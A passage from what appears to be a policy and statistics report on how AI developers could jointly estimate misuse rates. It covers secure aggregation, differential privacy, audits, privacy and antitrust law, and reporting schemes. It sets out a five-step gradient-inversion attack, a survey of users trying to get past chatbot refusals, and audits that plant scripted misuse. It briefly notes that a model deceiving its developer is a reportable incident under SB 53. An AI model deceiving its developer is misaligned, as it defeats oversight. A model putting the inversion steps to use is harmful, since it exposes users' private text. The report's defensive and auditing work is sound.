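where x_i lists the features of conversation i, p_i is its probability of misuse under the model, and y_i is 1 for misuse and 0 otherwise. Suppose a small developer has 1,000 conversations with one event, and the starting estimate gives every conversation a probability of 1 in 10,000. With yes-or-no features, the first sum is at most 0.1 in any entry. The second is 1 for each feature of the misuse conversation and 0 for the others. An entry between −1 and −0.9 therefore means that the conversation had the feature, and one between 0 and 0.1 means that it didn't. The recipient learns all 20 features of the conversation, which may be enough to identify the account. For developer A, the same entries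 would combine 400 events and say little about any one of them.

Gradients reveal far more if the model has millions of parameters, as it would if the developers jointly trained a language model to detect misuse. *SOMP* (2026) traces the first attacks to 2019, when researchers reconstructed private training data from shared gradients. In the basic method, described in *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026), the attacker starts with random data, computes its gradient, and adjusts the data until that gradient matches the observed one. Recent versions can recover text almost perfectly. *TIGER* (2026) adds that a malicious server can extract even more by altering the model it sends out, although participants who audit the model may notice.

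Averaging the gradients doesn't prevent these attacks. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that one participant can recover the others' sentences from the average:

1. The attacker subtracts its own gradient from the average, which leaves the other participants' gradients.
2. It looks for the words in their data. In many models, only words that appeared in the training text have non-zero entries in one part of the gradient.
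3. It builds candidate sentences from these words, guided by the gradient and by how natural each sentence sounds to the model.
4. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced, and keeps the candidates whose gradients are present in the remainder.
5. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and searches again, since the remaining sentences are now easier to find.

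Shrikanth and colleagues' attack recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly, and every sentence it confirmed was correct. Earlier attacks recovered none exactly from averages over so much text. But the attack targeted the training of full language models, with no noise added. A logistic regression with 21 coefficients sends 21 numbers, which can't hold the text of millions of conversations. This is a good reason to use counts or a small model where they can answer the question.

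### Secure aggregation with three developers

In the simplest form of secure aggregation, each pair of developers agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of them adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels in the sum. The table shows this for the events of A, B and C. All calculations keep only the last four digits, so 10,557 becomes 557, and add 10,000 to a negative result.

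| | Events | Mask of A and B | Mask of A and C | Mask of B and C | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | +7,312 | +2,845 | | 557 |
| B | 900 | −7,312 | | +5,096 | 8,684 |
| C | 10 | | −2,845 | −5,096 | 2,069 |

The three numbers sent add up to 11,310, and the last four digits give the correct total of 1,310. Each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9,999, so someone who sees only the 557 learns nothing about A's count.

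The developers can add up their denominators in the same way, using more digits. To protect the gradients in the surrogate method, each developer can multiply its average gradient by its number of conversations, round the entries to a fixed number of decimal places, and mask them.

With only three developers, however, the total reveals a lot. A can subtract its own figures and learn that B and C together had 910 events in 3.05 million conversations, a rate of 2.98 in 10,000. Because C is so small, this is almost exactly B's rate of 3.0. If A and C share their figures, they can calculate B's exactly. Secure aggregation works better when there are more developers and none dominates the total.

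If C's system fails after A and B have sent their numbers, the sum is useless because it still contains C's masks. A and B could start again without C, but each would then learn the other's count by subtracting its own from the total. The developers should therefore agree on a minimum number of participants for computing a total.

### Encrypted statistics in practice

Boston employers have used similar cryptography for about a decade to measure wage gaps. Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) explains that software splits each employer's payroll data into pieces and masks them with random numbers. Boston Women’s Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* lists 69 companies with 112,600 employees in the 2016 report, and 134 with 156,000 in 2021.

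According to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026), the 2025 round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations, about 11% of the metropolitan area's employees. Women earned 12 cents less per dollar than men, compared with 21 cents less in 2023. Men's average performance pay had fallen by 40%, but the researchers could not explain from their data why men's pay had declined. Employers take part voluntarily, so a change in which ones do could also affect the trend, much as a shift in traffic can change a pooled misuse rate.

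Massachusetts has since extended the technique to wage reports that companies must file by law, as Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* describes. Such mandatory reporting is closer to what a ministry might require of AI developers.

Companies have also combined figures on security failures, which are about as embarrassing as misuse. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that computes on encrypted data. Each participant has to help unlock the result (Help Net Security, *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*). In the first test, six large firms compared their use of 171 security measures and their losses from 49 incidents (Vumetric, *MIT scientists unveil cybersecurity aggregation platform to gauge effective measures*, 2020). MIT News reports that three types of failure, including failures to prevent malware attacks, had each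 caused total losses of more than $1 million.

The test took a lot of manual work. Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues (2022) note in *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* that people had to enter the data at terminals with no network connection, that the system could only count and add, and that one firm had formatted its data wrongly. They also mention pilots in which British financial institutions combine encryption with joint model training to detect cybercrime.

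Their own system draws data automatically from the software that many organisations use to record threats. For counts of malware incidents, encryption added negligible delay compared with the databases' response time. A logistic regression trained on almost a million records with 39 features predicted the threat level with 96% accuracy, with or without encryption. The counts were synthetic and the records came from a public source, so these tests show that the computation is feasible, but not that rivals would agree to take part.

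A joint misuse model would be harder to fit entirely under encryption. This kind of encryption handles only addition and multiplication efficiently, so Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues approximated the logistic curve with a polynomial. An error of 0.001 in a probability hardly matters when events are common, but it is ten times a misuse rate of 1 in 10,000. AI developers can avoid this error by computing their gradients on their own servers and using encryption only to add the gradients together.

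### Adding noise to a count

Secure aggregation doesn't protect against inferences from the total. Differential privacy limits these inferences by adding random noise. If any two sets of logs differ only in one account's data, the probability of any published result can differ between them by at most a factor of exp(ε), where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.105, so one account can change the probability of any result by only about 10%.

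For a count, the usual choice is noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. If one account can change the count by at most Δ, the standard deviation of the noise is

√2 × Δ/ε

| Most events one account can contribute | Standard deviation at ε = 1 | Standard deviation at ε = 0.1 | Share of the 1,310 events at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 14 | 1% |
| 5 | 7 | 71 | 5% |
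| 50 | 71 | 707 | 54% |

If each account can contribute only one event, the noise hardly affects the joint rate. The audits in the earlier example gave the total a standard error of about 138 events, and noise of 14 raises this only to 139. The same noise would make C's own count useless, because C has only 10 events. If one account can contribute 50 events, noise of 707 makes even the joint rate very imprecise.

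The developers can reduce the noise by counting at most five events per account, but the total will then be too low if any account has more than five. They can avoid this bias by instead counting the accounts with at least one event. Either way, the privacy guarantee applies to each account rather than each person, so someone with 20 accounts gets a much weaker guarantee, with an ε of 2 instead of 0.1.

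Noise would also have protected the subscriber who left C. With ε = 0.1 and at most one event per account, the difference between the two reports would have a standard deviation of 20, so nobody could detect a change of one event. But each further report about the same people weakens the guarantee. Twelve monthly reports at ε = 0.1 could add up to a total ε of 1.2 for someone who appears in all of them. To keep the total for the year at 0.1, the developers would need to add noise with a standard deviation of 170 to each month's count.

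This noise protects individual users but does little to hide how many conversations a company handles. If the developers count at most 1,000 conversations per account, the noise on A's denominator has a standard deviation of about 14,000 at ε = 0.1. A's rivals could still estimate its total of 10 million conversations to within a fraction of a per cent. The developers therefore need secure aggregation to protect their traffic figures, as well as differential privacy to protect their users.

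### Who adds the noise

If the developers trust a coordinating body with their exact counts, it can add noise once to the total. With one event per account and ε = 0.1, that noise has a standard deviation of 14 events. If each developer adds its own noise before sending its count, the standard deviation for the total grows with the square root of the number of developers, to 24 for three and 35 for six. This is still small compared with 1,310 events, so the joint count remains acceptable. The separate counts are distorted much more, especially C's.

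With secure aggregation, the developers can get close to the lower figure without trusting anyone with their counts. Each adds a smaller amount of normally distributed noise to its count, and only the noisy total is revealed. A developer can subtract its own noise from the total, so the noise from the others has to be enough to protect their counts. With three developers, each should supply half the required variance instead of a third. The standard deviation of the noise in the total is then 22% higher than if a trusted body had added it.

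Two methods from 2026 add noise to the summaries that sites send for a one-shot linear fit. Alsulaimawi points out that each site needs to add noise only once, whereas methods with many rounds lose some privacy in each one. By the paper's formula, 200 rounds at ε = 0.1 each would give a total ε of about 8.9, if the guarantee in each round may fail with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The allowed factor is then more than 7,000, so the guarantee is very weak. Eight such rounds would give a total ε of at most 0.8.

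Noise on a large table can do more harm than noise on a single count. Alsulaimawi warns that when ε is below 0.5, the noise can make the coefficient calculation unstable, and recommends using secure aggregation and adding noise only to the sum.

Hanada and colleagues apply the same idea to models in which each site has its own intercept. Each site adds normally distributed noise to every entry of its tables, with a standard deviation of

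Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε

where Δ is now the most that one record can change the whole table, and δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. For yes-or-no variables, Δ is at most twice the number of variables. With 20 features and the misuse label, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1 in 100,000, the standard deviation is about 400 for every entry. The entry for misuse from new accounts would be 160 at A, 500 at B and 2 at C, so the noise would overwhelm two of the three.

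In their simulations, moderate noise made records much harder to reconstruct, while the estimates stayed fairly accurate as the number of sites grew. With strong privacy and few sites, the standard errors became unstable. There are only a few large AI developers, so they would face this problem. Both methods also apply only to linear models.

### Testing for differences without seeing the counts

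Protecting the summaries makes the results harder to check. If a ministry sees only the combined total of 1,310 events in 13.05 million conversations, it can't tell that B's rate is 7.5 times A's. Encryption also prevents anyone from inspecting the inputs for obvious mistakes, such as one firm's wrongly formatted data in the SCRAM test.

The developers can see some of the differences. Developer A knows that its rate is 0.4 in 10,000 and can calculate that the others average 2.98, so it could tell the ministry that the pooled rate is a poor estimate of A's rate. But A may have no reason to say so, and the ministry should not have to rely on A to volunteer this.

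A better solution is to compute the test for differences under encryption. The earlier formula for Cochran's Q, which measures how far apart the developers' rates are, can also be written as

Q = Σ w_j θ̂_j² − (Σ w_j θ̂_j)²/Σ w_j

where θ̂_j is developer j's log rate and w_j is one divided by its variance. Each developer can calculate its own w_j, w_j θ̂_j and w_j θ̂_j², and secure aggregation can add them up. With rates per 10,000 and audit errors of 14%, the sums for A, B and C are 101.9, 17.4 and 100.3, which give the same Q of 97 as before. The ministry would know that the developers' rates differ without seeing any of them.

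However, the developers should not reveal the three sums. A could subtract its own contributions from these sums and from the totals of events and conversations, leaving five equations for the four unknown counts of B and C. It could solve for those counts if it knew B's and C's audit errors. The cryptographic protocol should therefore reveal only Q, or only whether Q exceeds the threshold. This requires multiplication, division and perhaps a comparison under encryption, which is more complex than addition but still a tiny computation for three companies.

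If the test finds a difference, the ministry learns that a single rate would be misleading, but not which developer is different or why. It could ask for more detail only in those cases, and the developers could agree in advance to then send their separate counts to a body bound to secrecy. If they have added noise to their counts, they must include its variance in w_j, or the noise could look like a real difference. C might not be able to take part, because noise could make its count negative, and a negative rate has no logarithm.

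### What data-protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information. Information is anonymous only if nobody could identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. A rate based on 13.05 million conversations should easily meet this condition. C's two reports might not, because together they reveal what one subscriber did.

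To produce the counts, each developer has to process personal data in its logs. The GDPR generally treats using data for statistics as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected it, provided the company has suitable safeguards. The company must not use the results to make decisions about particular people, so a developer couldn't rely on this rule to ban accounts.

Encryption doesn't exempt developers from the GDPR. Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues describe encrypted computation as a way to build privacy into a system and an additional safeguard when sending data abroad. They also warn that joint training without further protection raises GDPR concerns because attackers may recover data from the summaries.

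AI developers already exchange information more sensitive than misuse counts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* states that material its members share may occasionally include online identifiers, information about users' prompts and the model's replies, and the times of suspected misuse. The Forum limits the use of personal data to AI safety and security, and in Europe it may rely on its "legitimate interest" in safety as the legal basis for processing that data. A joint misuse rate would require much less personal data, though rivals would learn more about each company's business.

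### What competition law allows

Competition law restricts sharing information that could help rivals coordinate prices or output. A misuse rate is unlikely to help them do this, but monthly traffic figures by product could. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat truly aggregated data as much less risky than figures for individual companies.

American guidance used to be more specific. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have withdrawn healthcare policy statements that protected certain exchanges of information (DLA Piper, 2026). These statements covered surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran the survey and the data were more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each figure, and none could account for more than 25% of it. Developers A, B and C would fail the last two conditions, because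 there are only three of them, and A has 77% of the conversations and B has 69% of the events.

In 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The FTC acknowledges that this left industry without guidance. In 2026, the agencies asked for public comments on what new guidance should cover, including information and data sharing.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts the closest official statement, a 2014 declaration by the two agencies that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. A 2015 law then explicitly protected such sharing. Counts of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks might fit this precedent, but according to the article, the law doesn't cover the newer risks from AI. Counts of harassment would be even further from the law's purpose.

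Companies have been cautious in practice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three developers share information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. But according to Just Security, the Forum's executive director testified that members had not even discussed how to counter these attempts because of antitrust concerns.

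The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Senate, would give companies more certainty. It would let them exchange information about listed AI security risks, such as help with biological or cyber weapons, if they do so in good faith and exclusively for security purposes. A company that was sued would have to prove in court that it met these conditions. Recipients would also need internal controls to limit other uses of the information, and the bill would not protect exchanges of price or cost information. It would probably cover a joint rate for jailbreaks that help with weapons, but not one for ordinary fraud.

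Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year. The wider debate is about whether companies may jointly slow AI development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the administration's hostility to a broad exemption for that purpose. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law already permits genuine safety cooperation. Publishing a joint statistic restricts competition far less than agreeing to delay products, so developers might not need an exemption to do it.

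Developers can reduce the legal risk by having an independent body collect the counts, waiting at least three months before publication, and leaving out prices and customer names. The body should also check whether any developer could work out a rival's figures by subtracting its own from the total. A developer could do this with A, B and C, so the body might publish only the rate, rounded to the nearest 1 in 10,000, and withhold the total number of conversations.

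## Who is missing, and how reports can be checked

Every method so far assumes that the participating developers hold all the relevant logs and report on them honestly. No formula can replace logs that don't exist, or do much about false reports when there are only a few developers.

### Use that nobody counts

Estimates based on developers' logs miss some AI use. Anyone can download a model with open weights and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't see how it is used. Some business customers have contracts that require the developer to delete their prompts soon after the model answers them. Some developers also keep logs but won't contribute to the estimates.

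A developer could still run its detector on these customers' requests before deleting them, and keep only the totals. Reviewers then couldn't check whether the flags were correct, as with Microsoft's "eyes-off" Copilot data.

Suppose the developers' logs cover 80% of all conversations and have a misuse rate of 1.0 in 10,000, as in the example of developers A, B and C. If u is the misuse rate per 10,000 in the other 20%, the overall rate is

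0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × u

Since u can't be negative, the overall rate is at least 0.8. The logs alone give no useful upper limit, because the overall rate would exceed 20% if every unseen conversation were misuse. An analyst therefore has to assume a limit on how much more common misuse is among the unseen conversations.

| Misuse rate in the unseen 20% | Overall rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.8 |
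| Same as in the logs | 1.0 |
| 3 times as high | 1.4 |
| 6 times as high | 2.0 |
| 20 times as high | 4.8 |

Unseen use can lower the overall rate by at most a fifth, but it would double the rate if misuse were six times as common there as among the participating developers. A factor of six is plausible, since B's rate in the example is 7.5 times A's. More data from the participating developers wouldn't narrow this range. The 20% is a guess, because nobody counts conversations on private computers. If the unseen share were 40%, the same factor of six would triple the rate.

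People who want to misuse a model have a reason to choose one that nobody monitors, and stricter enforcement gives them more reason to do so. If bans drove half the misusers in the example to models running on their own computers, the joint rate would fall to about 0.5 in 10,000 even though misuse had not fallen. The coordinating body should therefore describe its figure as the rate in the participating developers' logs and publish a table like this one beside it.

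### Why developers might report too little

A developer that searches harder finds more misuse. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 cases of misuse among 10 million conversations, and one finds 900 while the other finds 300. They would report rates of 0.9 and 0.3 per 10,000 conversations, and a public ranking would favour the developer with the weaker detector.

Correcting for missed cases would close this gap only if both developers read enough unflagged conversations to find some. The coordinating body could reverse the incentive by ranking developers on the upper limit of their interval. In the earlier audit example, a developer that read 3,000 unflagged conversations and found nothing had an upper limit of about 11 in 10,000. If it read 100,000 and found one missed case, the limit would fall to about 1.4 in 10,000.

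Companies also have legal and commercial reasons to find less misuse. Gleave argues that developers gain from understating how serious a jailbreak is, because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside attacks. The same article cites legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will limit what they share if sharing exposes them to regulatory reporting requirements. A ministry that fined developers for high misuse rates would probably get worse data.

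Secure aggregation removes the ranking because it reveals only the total. A developer with a good detector loses little by reporting a high count, but a false count becomes much harder to notice. If B reported 90 events instead of 900, the total would fall from 1,310 to 500 and the joint rate from 1.0 to 0.4 in 10,000. The ministry couldn't tell which developer caused the drop. A could subtract its own figures and see that the combined rate of B and C had fallen from 2.98 to 0.33 in 10,000, but that drop would look suspicious only if B had reported honestly before. A might also say nothing, since a low joint rate makes the whole industry look safer.

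A cryptographic commitment would keep the counts hidden but still allow checks. Each developer publishes a scrambled version of its count before the calculation. Nobody can read the count from it, and the developer can't later substitute another number. Each quarter, an auditor picks one developer at random, opens its commitment in private and compares the count inside with the logs. The protocol also has to prove that the same count went into the total. With three developers, each has a one in three chance of an audit, so the penalty for a false report has to be more than three times what the developer would gain from it.

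### What a median can do

One absurd report can move an average by any amount, but a median is much harder to move. Minsker and Strawn (2017) note in *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation* that the median remains stable as long as at least half the sites work properly.

They study the median-of-means, which splits the records into k groups of n, takes the mean of each group and then the median of those means. In a joint estimate, each site's misuse rate would be one of the means. If all records come from the same distribution, the error is at most

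σ × (1.43 × γ/n + 3√(s/(kn)))

with a probability of at least 1 − 4exp(−2s). Here σ is the standard deviation of a single record, γ is larger when the distribution is more lopsided, and s sets the level of confidence. The second term shrinks at the same rate as the pooled estimate's standard error. For rare events, the first term is about 1.43 divided by the expected number of events per site, as a share of the misuse rate. That is 14% at ten events and 0.3% at 500. With many groups, the median's standard error is about 25% larger than the average's, which is a modest price for protection against bad reports.

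With k sites, this guarantee holds only if √(s/k), plus a term for lopsidedness, is at most 0.33. For 95% confidence, s has to be about 2.2, so there must be at least 21 sites even if their logs are enormous. With six sites or fewer, there is no guarantee at all. The bound may be stricter than necessary, but a more basic problem is that the theory assumes all sites are estimating the same true value, while misuse rates differ between AI developers.

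The rates of A, B and C are 0.4, 3.0 and 2.0 in 10,000. The median is C's 2.0, which is based on ten events and 0.4% of the conversations. If B falsely reports 0.3, the median falls by a factor of five, to A's 0.4, while the pooled rate falls by a factor of only 2.6.

If most developers are honest, the median falls between the lowest and highest honest rates. With a hundred similar sites, this range is narrow. When B lies, the honest rates are 0.4 and 2.0, so the range is too wide to be useful.

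Suppose three developers report misuse rates of 0.3, 2.5 and 3.0. The first may have unusually careful customers, or it may be hiding nine-tenths of its misuse. The reports are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can tell which case is true. Reports from two more developers would give a better idea of what is normal, but an unusual rate could still be true or false. Discarding the highest and lowest reports doesn't solve this problem, and with three developers it leaves only the median.

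Medians are more useful within one developer's logs. If a logging fault affects two days in a month, the median of the daily rates will hardly change. A real two-day wave of attacks would hardly change it either, so an analyst should compare the median with the mean and investigate any large gap. Neither the median nor this comparison protects against a dishonest developer, which controls the figures for every day.

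### Checks inside a developer's systems

An auditor can test a report by relabelling a random sample of conversations on the developer's servers, so the raw logs never leave them. Developers already need such samples to correct for detector errors, but in an audit the auditor has to independently choose the conversations and apply the common labelling rule.

Suppose B reports 0.3 cases of misuse per 10,000 conversations and the true rate is 3.0. In a random sample of 10,000 conversations, the auditor would expect to find three cases, against 0.3 if the report were true. An auditor who rejects the report after finding two or more cases will detect the misreporting about 80% of the time, and will wrongly accuse an honest developer about 4% of the time. If B had instead reported 1.5, half the true rate, the auditor would need about 60,000 conversations for similar accuracy. At one minute each,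 reading them would take 1,000 hours.

Checking is much easier if B hid misuse by marking flagged conversations as harmless. If 30% of the flagged conversations are real misuse and B reports 3%, a sample of 100 of them would contain about 30 cases of misuse instead of the three expected from B's report.

Relabelling can't reveal that part of the log is missing. A developer could leave out its API traffic and still pass an audit of everything else. The auditor should therefore compare the number of records with independent totals, such as the usage on customers' invoices.

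An auditor can test both the log and the detector by planting conversations. The auditor opens ordinary accounts, holds scripted conversations, and later looks for them in the log. If any are missing, the log is incomplete. The share of planted misuse that the detector flagged is an estimate of its sensitivity. If it flagged 180 of 200 planted cases, its sensitivity is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94%.

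The developer must not recognise these accounts, so the auditor should vary their languages, payment methods and habits. The coordinating body then has to subtract the planted cases from the developer's count, because 180 of them would raise B's 900 events by 20%. Like a common test set, planted conversations probably overstate sensitivity. They also require written permission. Gleave points out that probing for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security researchers may not clearly cover it. Someone at the company would have to approve the test without telling the team that runs the detector.

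### Comparison with what users say

Surveys offer a check that doesn't depend on developers. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week, and the researchers analysed full answers from 906 of these regular users.

Of the 906 regular users, 351 said that a chatbot had refused a task at least once, and 231 said they had tried to make one produce something it had refused. Those 231 are 25% of the regular users, or 28% of those who answered the question. Roughly half of them had tried once and half several times. Their three main motives, given about equally often, were entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and getting specific information.

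This figure is much higher than any misuse rate in the logs would be, partly because it counts people who have ever tried, while a log-based rate usually counts conversations in one period. Grosse and Ebert also define jailbreaking broadly enough to include any attempt to overcome a refusal. One participant was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Few of these attempts would break a rule against serious misuse.

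A rough conversion makes the two kinds of figure easier to compare. If each participant had held 250 conversations and "several times" meant three, the 231 people would have made 465 attempts in 226,500 conversations, or about 20 in 10,000. If a developer reported an attempt rate of 0.1 in 10,000 under an equally broad definition, an auditor would have good reason to ask why. The conversion depends too much on these assumptions to distinguish a rate of 10 in 10,000 from one of 20.

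Surveys can also reach people who use models on their own computers or from developers that don't take part, so repeated surveys could help estimate the share of use that participating developers don't see. Surveys measure serious misuse much less well. Grosse and Ebert acknowledge that self-reports may be inaccurate, and a criminal has little reason to answer truthfully. If 1 in 10,000 users seriously misused models, a sample of 906 would probably include none of them. The answers are also more than two years old, so a current comparison would need a new survey.

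### Who could require a joint rate

As of December 2026, none of the main reporting laws or proposed exchanges asks developers for a misuse rate.

| Scheme | Status | What it covers | Misuse rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to developers that sign it | Serious incidents | No |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Draft proposal, published in August 2026 | Security incidents and near misses involving AI agents | No |
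| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | None announced |

Incident reports alone are not enough to estimate a misuse rate, because each one starts with an event that crosses a threshold. A rate also requires the number of ordinary conversations and reports from months in which nothing serious happened.

SB 53 sets a very high threshold for reporting incidents. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. They also include harm from a "catastrophic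 risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model's deception of its developer can also count if it materially increases such a risk. A successful jailbreak wouldn't normally count unless it led to harm on this scale.

Each report gives the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary, but CalMatters (2025) notes that it will be anonymised, so readers won't learn which models were involved. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the due date of the first summary but no filed report.

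California's SB 53 also does little about false reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so it depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It does prohibit materially false statements about these risks, and National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. A developer that reported a false misuse rate for ordinary fraud would probably not violate this ban.

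A federal law might not change much. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal to write SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law and override state laws. If Congress kept California's definitions, the federal government would also receive reports of incidents rather than misuse rates.

The EU's code requires more detail about each case. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers that sign must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must describe the harm, the chain of events and the model's role, and keep the records for at least five years. An auditor could use those records to check whether a developer had left serious cases out of its misuse count, but the records wouldn't provide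 the denominator for a misuse rate.

China's rules come closer to covering everyday misuse. According to the same summary, a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to report unlawful content and users' misuse to the authorities. But these reports cover individual cases, so they don't show what share of use breaks the rules.

SAFE concerns failures of AI agents more than misuse by people. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes SAFE as a confidential system modelled on NASA's reporting scheme for aviation safety. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would disclose cases in which an AI system enters another organisation's systems without authorisation, and some near misses. They would send a first report within four business days and preserve evidence such as prompts and the agent's actions.

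That evidence would help an investigator, but the number of reports would depend on companies' willingness to file them. The proposal offers no formal legal protection for a company that discloses a damaging incident, and government agencies could take part only as observers. Cybersecurity Dive points out that OpenAI and Anthropic don't belong to the alliance behind SAFE, so two of the most important logs might be missing.

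The planned standards authority could do more for a joint rate, because its work would include certifying auditors. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies plan to launch it without government oversight. 李's Chinese account of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models.

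The three companies could ask the authority to set a common rule for misuse, and let certified auditors sample their logs. They wouldn't need a new law, though they would still have to comply with privacy and competition law. But the authority's enforcement powers have yet to be defined (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*), so it may be unable to make a member accept an audit.
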